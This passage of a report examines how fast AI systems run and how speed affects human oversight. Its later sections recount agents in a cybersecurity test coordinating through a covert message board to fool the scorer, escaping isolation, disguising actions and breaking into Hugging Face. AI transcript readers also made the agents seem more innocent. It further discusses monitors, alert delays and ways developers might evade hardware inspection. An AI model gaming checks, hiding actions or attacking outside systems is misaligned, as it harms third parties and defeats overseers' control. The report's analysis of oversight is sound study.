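But the argument holds only if efficiency improves faster than it has in the past. A developer who uses a doubling of efficiency to halve the training time has no gain left to make the model more capable. Each generation would therefore need more than one doubling, in less time than the previous generation took. Efficiency also improved while companies were buying many more chips for experiments, so the trend might slow if the number of chips stayed fixed.

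More researchers can make up for some of the missing experiments by planning the others more carefully, stopping failing runs early and testing ideas on small models. How much this helps depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research staff can substitute for computing power. In their basic model, staff were a good substitute. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, staff and computing power became complements, so adding staff without more computing power would achieve little. The dispute is mainly about which model fits better, and data from a few companies can't settle it.

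Direct experiments would be more informative. A company could give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same research problem and the same amount of computing for experiments, then measure how long each team takes to reach a given improvement. If the time stops falling while most agents wait for results, the sceptics are right about that kind of research. If larger teams keep getting faster because they choose better or smaller experiments, Forethought's case becomes much stronger. Further tests could show how many improvements found on small models still work at full size, and whether successive generations take less time to train while their abilities keep growing.

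## How quickly could a slow system reach real-time speed?

The answer depends mostly on why the system is slow. If a language model is ten times slower than a person because it generates tokens too slowly, its developer might fix that within weeks. In 2026, premium services ran leading models 8 to 14 times as fast as usual. Ordinary chips would take about 20 years to improve by the same amount. A thousandfold slowdown would probably last for years whatever the developer did. Faster chips would not speed up a system that spends its time waiting for experiments.

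### Three causes of slowness

A system has too few chips if a larger machine could do more of its work in parallel, such as a program that explores thousands of independent lines of reasoning on a handful of processors. The developer can buy or rent more chips, or wait for them to get cheaper. Adding chips helps until the model reaches its maximum speed, which for Llama 3 70B on H100 chips is about ten times its speed on a single chip.

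Other systems are slow because their steps must run one after another. A model that writes a million tokens of reasoning at 50 per second takes five and a half hours, and a second data centre wouldn't shorten that. To speed it up, the developer has to make each forward pass faster or use fewer of them.

The third cause is waiting for tools and physical processes, such as a program loading, a test finishing or a chemical reaction running its course. People wait for these too, so the slowdown factor for a one-day reaction is 1. Waiting raises the factor only if the system has a slower connection to its tools than a person does, or needs more rounds. A system that needs ten one-day reactions where an experienced chemist needs one has a factor of 10, however fast it computes.

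Most slow systems will have a mixture of these problems. Suppose a system takes 100 hours to do a job that takes a person one hour. It spends 50 hours on a search that has too few chips, 40 on writing tokens in sequence and 10 on waiting for tools. Using ten times as many chips cuts the search to 5 hours, and making serial processing eight times faster cuts the writing to 5. The job still takes 20 hours, because the system still spends 10 hours waiting for tools.

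### What a new generation of chips adds

Erdil used a model of serving costs, not timed runs, to compare three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, the V100, the A100 and the H100, on Llama 3 70B with one byte per weight. At a fixed cost per token, each generation was about 25% faster than the one before. The estimated maximum speed regardless of cost rose from 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s to 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s.

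Ten generations at that rate give a 9.3-fold gain (1.25^10). Nvidia has recently released a new generation about every two years, so a system running ten times slower than real time would take around 20 years to reach real-time speed.

Each new generation of chips should make a model only 14 to 26% faster, because memory bandwidth grows slowly and only part of that growth turns into speed. According to jianyuh's notes on a lecture by Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, bandwidth per chip grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each generation. The shortest possible time per token falls with the cube root of bandwidth.

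Memory capacity has also grown in step with bandwidth, and operators fill it with weights and caches. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 20 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes about 15 milliseconds, compared with 15 to 20 milliseconds on the two generations before it. If a chip reads its full memory once per token, it can make 50 to 70 passes per second in any of the three generations. Ordinary speeds in May 2026 were in this range or somewhat below it. Epoch AI found 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

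Linking more chips together has more potential, because all the linked chips can read weights at the same time. Nvidia linked 8 chips in the H100's generation and 72 in the next, Blackwell, and Pope expects about 500 or more for Rubin. Erdil's comparison stops before Blackwell, so his 25% leaves out any gain from the larger group. But engineers can't keep enlarging the group this quickly. According to the notes, cable bending, connector density, and the rack's weight, power supply and cooling are all close to their physical limits.

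Actual speeds have risen faster than 25% per generation. Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at about 8 tokens per second in April 2023, and the three models that Epoch AI checked three years later were roughly 4 to 7 times as fast, an increase by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 per year. Better software, including speculative decoding, probably accounts for much of the increase. GPT-4 may also have been unusually slow in its first weeks because demand was high.

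### Why cheaper work is not faster work

Prices fall much faster than speeds rise. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected past and current prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of achieving a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months.

The same work may take as long as before even when its price falls. Suppose a group of chips costs $100 an hour and makes 50 passes per second, each producing one token for each of 200 requests. It produces 36 million tokens an hour, at $2.78 per million. If better software lets the chips serve 400 requests without slowing down, the price halves to $1.39 per million, but each user still gets 50 tokens per second.

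Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Competition can cut a provider's profit without changing the speed. To estimate the algorithmic part, they look only at open models and divide out the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a factor of about 3 per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 3.22 for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

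How much a threefold gain in efficiency speeds up a system depends on where it comes from:

- If the model needs a third as many tokens for the same answer, it finishes in a third of the time.
- If it needs a third as many weights, Erdil's square-root rule makes it √3, or about 1.7, times as fast.
- If the chips only serve more requests per pass, the speed doesn't change.

Better algorithms could therefore make a system of fixed ability up to three times as fast each year, though the true rate is probably well below that.

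OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent example of a large fall in price with little gain in speed. OpenAI released it on 29 September 2026, 26 days after its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it scored one point below Astra and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI「GPT-6.1 Sol」発表、Astraに迫る性能 標準API料金は5分の1* (2026) gives a top speed of 300 tokens per second for OpenAI's fastest service, and Exame's *OpenAI lança GPT-6.1 Sol* (2026) gives 350 for GPT-6.1 Sol on that service. If the 300 figure is for Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than a quarter as much per task but is only 17% faster.

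A cheaper model can be slower. GPT-6.1 Sol costs 31% less per task than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but generates 10 to 30% more tokens, so its answers would take 10 to 30% longer at the same serial speed.

Falling prices still help indirectly, because an operator can spend the savings on speed.

### Chips with on-chip memory

The largest jumps in serial speed have come from chips that hold the weights in on-chip memory, which the arithmetic units can read much faster than off-chip memory. On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, and a Groq chip has only about 230 megabytes of it, as Erdil notes. Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so Groq's two- to threefold lead in speed requires a pipeline of over 300 chips just to store the model, which would fit on a single H100.

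Cerebras takes the idea further by making one processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Cerebras hardware ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*). That is up to 14 times the model's standard speed and 90 times Steinhardt's estimate for human inner speech. Writing for Cerebras, Er (2026) calculates in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that this was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the accelerated version of Claude Opus 4.8.

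Both companies had a commercial interest in advertising a high speed, and 750 is the maximum speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many requests reach it. Few customers could use the service. It began as a preview for a selected group, and in November Cerebras's chief executive said that demand far exceeded capacity, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026). OpenAI had to limit how much each customer could use. Its contract with Cerebras provides for 750 megawatts of these systems, in stages until 2028.

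A more extreme design would build the weights of one finished model permanently into the chip's circuits. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists this among its routes to lower delay, along with faster clocks and heavier cooling. The chip could never run a newer model, which is a drawback when developers replace their models every few months.

### The price of speed

Operators can also serve some users faster on ordinary chips by sharing the chips among fewer requests. They charge more for this, as the table shows. A dash means the sources give no price.

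| Service in 2026 | Speed relative to standard | Price per million output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode, February | 2.5 | $150 | Willison |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, fast mode | up to 2.5 | $50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | up to 2.5 | $40 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast, August | up to 14 | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast, September | up to 8 | – | Harris; Mynavi News |
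| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 8 | $60 | Exame |

When Anthropic introduced fast mode, it cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). The price of fast output fell by almost three quarters within the year, based on the prices Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists for later models. The fast price for GPT-6.1 Sol is six times its standard $10.

Pope's lecture explains why speed is so expensive. A smaller batch finishes each pass sooner, but it splits the expense of reading the weights among fewer requests, so each token costs more.

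A developer who accepts an even slower system can't expect to save much money. Each request needs its own arithmetic and cache, and a larger batch doesn't reduce either, so an operator can't offer a very slow service at a tenth of the normal price.

Customers seem willing to pay for speed. Erdil found that 2024 prices and speeds fitted his model best if a token's value grew with about the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast was worth about eight times as much. On that assumption, 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times the price, and even the first version of fast mode was a bargain. This gives companies a strong reason to turn cheaper computing into faster service. But the estimate rests on one year's market, and many jobs can run overnight.

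### Gains from software

OpenAI launched a faster version of Astra less than four weeks after Astra itself, which shows how quickly software can help. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reports for Nvidia that the faster version generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as the standard one on Blackwell chips, and attributes the speedup to continuous improvements in OpenAI's software. Some of the gain may instead come from sharing the chips among fewer users, since OpenAI charges six times the standard price for the same service for GPT-6.1 Sol.

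The code could certainly have been faster. Epoch AI fitted its calculation of serving speeds to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. On average, the chips reached 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on every pass. Reading Kimi's 500 gigabytes of weights on a 72-chip rack takes 0.87 milliseconds at full bandwidth and 2.9 milliseconds at 30%. Adding the 5 milliseconds brings a pass to 7.9 milliseconds, so perfect software would make it at most about nine times as fast. The achievable gain is smaller because some of the lost time is the unavoidable delay of messages between chips.

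Storing each weight in fewer bits brings only a limited gain in speed. In Erdil's calculation for Llama 3 70B, the best-value speed rises from 83 tokens per second at 16 bits to 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore makes the model 47% faster, while the cost per million tokens falls by two-thirds, from $0.70 to $0.23. After that, there are few bits left to remove. The speed gain can be larger when the smaller weights allow a model to fit on a single chip or node for the first time.

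Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. By the square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the weights runs about 3.2 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the computing per answer tenfold if they spend 10 to 100 times as much on training. The small model may also lack some of the large one's abilities. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* reports that a smaller version of a coding model writes over 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI offered it alongside the full version.

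Some models write many tokens at once. Mercury 2, the fastest model on Artificial Analysis's list, is a diffusion model, which produces a rough version of a whole text and improves all of it over repeated passes. If a text of 500 tokens needs 50 passes, the model writes an average of ten tokens per pass. Diffusion models are not yet among the most capable, so it is unclear how much of this speed advantage a system as capable as the best models would keep.

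Shorter reasoning has no ceiling of this kind, because a system that needs a hundredth of the tokens finishes writing in a hundredth of the time. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* proposes cutting unneeded branches from the reasoning, training the model to do in a few passes what it used to write out, and running several short attempts in parallel and picking the best. All its methods together could cut the time a fast model takes to write one small program from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, but this 150-fold gain is the essay's guess. Nobody has measured how quickly reasoning gets shorter at a fixed level of ability, although that rate matters more to the forecast than any property of chips.

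### Delays that remain

Faster token generation speeds up only one part of a job. According to Diario TI, the other parts are processing the input, waiting for the first token, calling tools and communicating with outside systems. Anthropic likewise says that its fast mode improves tokens per second, not the time to the first token.

In desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took 89.5 seconds per task, during which it wrote about 1,600 tokens and spent 12.7 seconds waiting for the computer. If its standard speed is an eighth of 300 tokens per second, or 37.5, it wrote for about 43 seconds. The remaining 34 seconds must have gone mostly to input processing and other delays in the service. Writing eight times as fast would cut the writing time from 43 seconds to 5 and the whole task to 52 seconds, making the agent only 1.7 times as fast.

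Faster models can still change how people organise experiments. OpenAI's researchers often started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results the next morning. With the faster service, OpenAI says, they can go through several rounds in a working day. This works when most of the delay is in the model or the analysis, but a faster model won't shorten the three days a cell culture might need to grow.

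Operators can run trials in parallel if no trial depends on the result of another. A laboratory with a hundred set-ups can finish a hundred independent one-day trials in a day. To shorten a series of dependent trials, the system has to learn more from each one or replace some with simulations. The rate of progress on these methods varies by field, so a general forecast isn't possible.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

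Developers keep using their efficiency gains to build systems that do more work per answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching any given benchmark score is falling, but the price of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because the models get larger and reason for longer.

If longer reasoning caused all of that rise, the time per answer would also rise 3 to 18 times per year at a constant serial speed. If larger models caused all of it, the time per answer would rise 1.7 to 4.2 times per year under the square-root rule. Both are far more than a 25% gain every two years, which is about 12% per year. On these numbers, each new frontier system could be slower than the last, even though any given level of ability gets faster over time.

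Output speeds rose between 2023 and 2026, however, and agents got faster on the same desktop tasks. Developers can't let answers take ever longer if customers won't wait for them. But customers might well accept a slow system if it could do something valuable that no other system could, such as solve an important research problem in a month.

### How long each slowdown would last

The table shows how many years it would take to bring a slowdown factor down to 1. In each row the system has only one cause of slowness and the developer uses only one remedy. If speed grows *g* times per year, the time needed is

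years = log(slowdown factor) / log(*g*)

The rows use these assumptions:

- Prices for a fixed ability go on falling 5 to 10 times per year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and the developer's budget stays the same.
- The world's capacity to run AI models goes on growing 3.4 times per year, as Epoch AI estimates, and the developer keeps the same share of it.
- When a system has too few chips, its speed grows in proportion to the computing it can use, with no ceiling.
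- A new chip generation arrives every two years and adds 25% to the speed of a fixed model.
- The premium service makes the model eight times as fast at once, and later chips still add 25% per generation.
- Algorithms get three times as efficient per year at a fixed ability, and the whole gain takes the form named in the row.

| Cause | Remedy | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
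| Too few chips | Falling prices, fixed budget | 1.0–1.4 years | 2.0–2.9 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Too few chips | Constant share of growing capacity | 1.9 years | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Steps in sequence | New chip generations | 21 years | 41 | 62 |
| Steps in sequence | Premium service, then new chips | 2 years | 23 | 43 |
| Steps in sequence | Smaller models | 4.2 years | 8.4 | 13 |
| Steps in sequence | Fewer tokens | 2.1 years | 4.2 | 6.3 |
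| Waiting, independent trials | More set-ups | as long as it takes to build 10 | to build 100 | to build 1,000 |
| Waiting, dependent trials | Fewer rounds, simulation | no general rate | no general rate | no general rate |

The rows for too few chips suit a system whose work consists of many independent searches, but they are too optimistic for a single language model, which soon reaches its ceiling. The rows for smaller models and fewer tokens are the most uncertain. Using the 90% interval for algorithmic progress, a tenfold gain from fewer tokens takes 1.2 to 5.3 years, and a tenfold gain from smaller models takes 2.4 to 11 years.

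A developer would use several remedies at once. If a system were 100 times too slow, the developer could buy the premium service and would then need a further 12.5-fold speedup. Smaller models would provide that in 4.6 years, and fewer tokens would provide it in 2.3 years. The times in the table can't just be combined, though, because the remedies overlap. The falling prices in the top row already include the effect of smaller models, and a smaller model may gain less from special chips.

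Earlier slow systems fall within this range. Simulations of a fixed piece of cortex took about six years to become ten times faster on ordinary hardware, and as little as two years on specially designed hardware.

### Years or weeks?

One long-standing forecast is that the first human-level AI will start at about human speed and get faster over several years with Moore's law. The opposing forecast is that it will become far faster within weeks. In one version of the second forecast, a system that already thinks 500 times as fast as a person doubles its speed by making better use of its processors' cache, then earns money to rent more computers.

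The slower forecast assumes that researchers know how to build such a system well before they can afford the hardware. When they do build it, they use the largest machine they can pay for, so they have no spare capacity to run it faster, and they have already spent years improving the software. Under those conditions, progress does have to wait for cheaper hardware. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold gain takes about five years.

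But Moore's law mainly makes computing cheaper. That would help a brain emulation that has too few chips, but a language model with a long chain of steps would gain only about 25% in speed per chip generation. For language models, algorithms provide a threefold yearly gain, nearly twice the 1.6-fold gain from this version of Moore's law. Overcoming a large slowdown may therefore take years, but that estimate depends mostly on how fast software improves.

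A jump within weeks requires either a large reserve of hardware or very inefficient software. Whether a hardware reserve exists depends partly on how much computing power human-level thought needs. Estimates for the brain range from about 10^15 to 10^19 operations per second. At the low end, a single modern chip would be enough in principle, and the right algorithm could run very fast as soon as it was first run. At the high end, even 1,000 such chips would fall short by a factor of 10.

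The developer would need access to spare hardware. In 2026 it was scarce, because demand for tokens was growing faster than capacity and demand for the fastest chips exceeded supply. A developer could still move chips from ordinary users to one important system, as long as that system could use them. This would take days and is probably the easiest way to get a sudden speed-up.

The best evidence for a sudden gain from software is the faster version of Astra, which arrived within 26 days and which Astra itself may have helped produce. In Nvidia's announcement, OpenAI's head of inference says Astra can write high-performance code for Nvidia's chips. This resembles the cache improvement in the forecast, at least on a small scale. But it is only one speedup. If perfect software could make a pass at most about nine times as fast, a developer who has already made it eight times as fast with better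 code can't repeat that gain on the same chips.

Sceptics of the jump add that human researchers will have found the easy improvements by the time a system reaches their level. Chess gives some reason to doubt this, because ordinary programmers kept improving chess programs long after the programs had overtaken the best players, though those improvements took years.

A slow system would also struggle to speed itself up within weeks. If its slowdown factor is 100, an optimisation that takes a skilled engineer one week would take it almost two years, unless it could divide the work among many copies. Human engineers would have to do the work, or other AI systems that were already fast at programming, many of which existed by 2026.

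A roughly tenfold speedup within weeks therefore has a precedent, and a developer who urgently wanted a faster system could probably repeat it if nobody had yet tuned that system's software. There is no precedent for a thousandfold speedup, which would require a method that removes most of the steps. Nobody can say whether researchers would find such a method in a week or in ten years.

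## What do speed and delay mean for human oversight?

A slow AI system gives people more time to notice a mistake and stop it, but only if somebody is watching and ready to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had received a relevant warning two weeks earlier, so stopping the agents promptly would have helped more than running them more slowly. People can no longer read everything AI agents write, and laboratories now leave most of the reading to other AI models. Governments could also regulate the hardware, for example by limiting the links between chips or checking where the chips are. Few such rules were in force by early December 2026, although a US bill on locating chips was close to passing.

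### How many people it takes to read along

If a system writes its reasoning no faster than a person reads, one supervisor can follow all of it and interrupt when something looks wrong. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, 238 words per minute, one person can keep up with about 5.3 tokens per second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces 2,250 words per minute, which is more than nine people can read even if they split the text. Supervising it all week would take about 40 people, each working 40 of the 168 hours.

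Slow copies cause the same problem once there are enough of them:

| System | Total tokens per second | Readers needed at once | Staff needed for a full week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at 5 tokens per second | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| One model at 50 | 50 | 9 | 40 |
| One model at 750 | 750 | 142 | 600 |
| 1,000 copies at 1 token per second | 1,000 | 189 | 790 |
| 1,200 copies at 50 | 60,000 | 11,300 | 47,600 |

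The thousand copies in the fourth row each write at a fifth of reading speed, but keeping up with all of them takes more readers than keeping up with the fastest single model. All these numbers are minimums, because checking reasoning takes longer than reading it.

Supervisors can read a sample instead. Suppose they read a random share *f* of an agent's steps, and a harmful plan takes *k* steps, any of which would reveal it. The chance that they see at least one of these steps is

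1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If staff read 1% of an agent's steps and a harmful plan takes ten steps, they have about a 10% chance of reading at least one of those steps. If the agent works ten times more slowly, the same staff can read 10% of the steps, and the chance rises to about 65%. Slowness therefore helps even when nobody can read everything, though it helps very little against harm that takes only one step.

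### How much time slowness gives

Let *D* be the time a person would need to get from the first visible sign of trouble to an act that nobody can undo, and let *s* be the system's slowdown factor. People can prevent the act if

*s* × *D* > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the system

If a task would take a person eight hours, a system with a slowdown factor of 10 takes 80 hours, which gives overseers several working days to respond. A system with a factor of 0.1 takes 48 minutes.

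The main objection is that a slow system may not stay slow. Its developer could move it to the kind of premium service that ran leading models 8 to 14 times faster in 2026, which would cut the 80 hours to between 6 and 10. The developer's supervisors should know about such a move, but a regulator might not. If a thief stole the weights, no one outside would know how fast the thief was running them. The weights of a model like Kimi K2.6 fit in a 500-gigabyte file, which takes a little over an hour to copy at 1 gigabit per second. A safety plan that depends on a system being slow should therefore also work if the system runs ten times faster.

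Slow systems also take longer to test. If a system with a slowdown factor of 10 works on a project that would take a person a month, each trial takes ten months. Its developer would be tempted to test it only on short tasks, and could miss problems that appear only during long ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it in July 2026 on a research model it did not plan to release and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

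OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages there in folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. They were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

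The table combines the main events from the reports by OpenAI and METR. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package store, and shut it down |
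| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start the new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals its internal settings to an agent |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents post Hugging Face passwords and keys on the board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
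| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, but OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until about nine days after the first command on a Hugging Face server, and more than three weeks after the June alert.

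### Speed, number or monitoring?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was slow enough for people to follow. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of one every 22 seconds, although many came in bursts and the list may be incomplete.

A small team could even have read the message board. METR counted about 63,000 messages, not including files. If they averaged 35 words, about the length of an example in its report, four people could have read them all in a week, or about 150 hours of work in total. Understanding them would have taken longer, because they were full of abbreviations and references to other messages.

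Speed mattered more once the agents were inside Hugging Face's system. In under 13 hours, on a weekend, they went from running code in one small part of it to controlling several groups of servers. They also needed only about a day to get back on the internet by another route after OpenAI repaired the package store and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The number of agents probably made a larger difference. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, just to gather information for the others. However, OpenAI traces the main chain of break-in steps to a single agent, which drew on what others had shared.

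The lack of monitoring and of a firm response mattered most. The June alert came 14 days before the break-in. The staff who investigated it already knew that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that stopping the run was not necessary. On 5 July the senior staff responsible for such incidents still didn't understand how important the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance.

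If the agents had been ten times slower, the 14 days might have become 140. That would have given staff more chances to reconsider, but they already had enough time to stop the run. The slowdown would also have delayed later alerts, since the agents' own actions triggered them.

### Automated monitors and the delay they add

METR's team needed the agents' full transcripts to reconstruct what had happened. There were about 1,300, often many millions of tokens long. Even at 1 million tokens each, one person would need 34 working years to read them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. By the end, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens per minute, equal to the reading speed of 1.3 million people.

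The AI readers were fast but unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying and made its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. They also wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because about 7% contained actions that agents had disguised as something else. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

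Hugging Face used AI in the same way while it was under attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted system first detected the break-in, and that AI agents analysed over 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. A defender who has to find and set up such a model during an attack loses some of the time AI would save.

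Laboratories now also use a second model to monitor an agent as it works, checking its reasoning and actions for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. Some monitors check an action before it takes effect, which delays the agent. Others let the agent continue and alert people afterwards, so people respond later.

OpenAI uses both kinds. Its coding tool can ask another model to review any action that needs special permission before the action runs. If a review took three seconds and the agent needed one in each of its six rounds, a 90-second desktop task would take 108 seconds, or 20% longer. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each round instead, the task would take 270 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's slowdown factor on such tasks would rise from 0.8 to 2.4, making it slower than people instead of faster. Faster chips don't shorten human approval, so it is another sequential step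 that limits the total speedup under Amdahl's law.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying in one of its training or test runs. The most serious alerts go to staff who are on call at all hours. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. An agent could therefore act for an hour or more before anyone stops it, since the monitor also needs time to recognise the problem.

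In the July timeline, a Hugging Face server's passwords and keys appeared on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak from that server. An alert within an hour of the leak could have come too late to prevent this, but it would have come well before the agents ran their first command on the server, more than 11 hours after the leak.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and the June alert shows that they may not. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

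### Limits on the links between chips

Governments can regulate the machines that large models need, even though they can't read an agent's reasoning. They could, for example, limit how fast chips exchange data, because training depends on that exchange much more than running a finished model does.

The United States tried this in its export controls. Under an October 2022 rule, companies needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it exceeded a certain computing power and could also exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its best chips with slower links. The H800 had nearly the same computing power as the H100, but its links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

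The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of these H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip for communication and limited how many nodes each token's data could go to. Working around the slower links took some computing power and a good deal of programming, but the company could still train the model.

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department replaced the interconnect limit with stricter limits on computing power. In April 2025 it briefly restricted interconnect again by requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that another bill on chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act, was part of the annual defence package that Congress was preparing in early December 2026.

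Limiting bandwidth barely slows a model answering one request, because the messages between its chips are then so small that delay accounts for nearly all the time they take. To reduce serial speed, a regulator would have to lengthen the delay, which no export rule has done.

Proposals for a treaty to pause AI training go much further and would have inspectors replace the fast cables between racks with slow ones, or install devices that measure the traffic. A finished model could still serve users, because each rack only has to receive questions and send answers. A company that processes 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of 3 million H100s, roughly what Google had in 2025, handles about 6,000 tokens per second for every 100 chips. That is around 20 kilobytes of text per second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would be more than enough.

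Ordinary training would be impractical under that limit. Each exchange of 10 gigabytes of compressed gradients would take 28 hours, so a run with 235,000 exchanges would need about 750 years for transmission alone. The main objection is that developers could train with fewer exchanges. If each rack trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges, transmission would take 18 months.

Reinforcement learning would be even harder to stop, because most of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which looks like ordinary use of the model. A developer could generate the attempts on inspected racks and calculate the updates in a small hidden data centre. Sending a new version of a 3-gigabyte model to a rack at 100 kilobytes per second would take over eight hours, but this kind of training can tolerate such delays.

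Supporters reply that inspectors could erase the racks' memory every few minutes. In five minutes only 30 megabytes could get through, far too little for a capable model. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of requests on the declared model and compare the answers. They would need at least part of the model's weights to do this, and companies and governments would be reluctant to hand those over. No treaty of this kind exists, and the checks are still prototypes or ideas.

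### Caps on an AI's processing speed

A government or developer could also slow the system down on purpose. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting an AI's operations per second to the number a human brain performs, and restricting its memory. The aim is to prevent a system that thinks like a person but much faster.

A processing limit based on the human brain is hard to set because the estimates that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite range from 10^8 to 10^17 operations per second. Llama 3 70B needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10^8 operations per second, it would take 23 minutes to write one token, and at 10^17 it could write about 700,000 tokens per second across all requests. The proposed memory limit is also out of date. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, but the weights of Mistral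 7B, a small model, already take up 14.2 gigabytes.

A limit on tokens per second for each request would serve the purpose better. One person could read along at 5 tokens per second. But the operator could run a thousand copies, and a system could learn to express more in each token. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that hardware limits alone are not enough, because a system could reason better than people without being faster, or buy more computing power online. They assume that developers would add limits in software.

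Customers already pay extra for faster service, so a company that capped the speed of its AI systems would probably lose business to competitors. A legal cap would remove that disadvantage within one country but not between countries.

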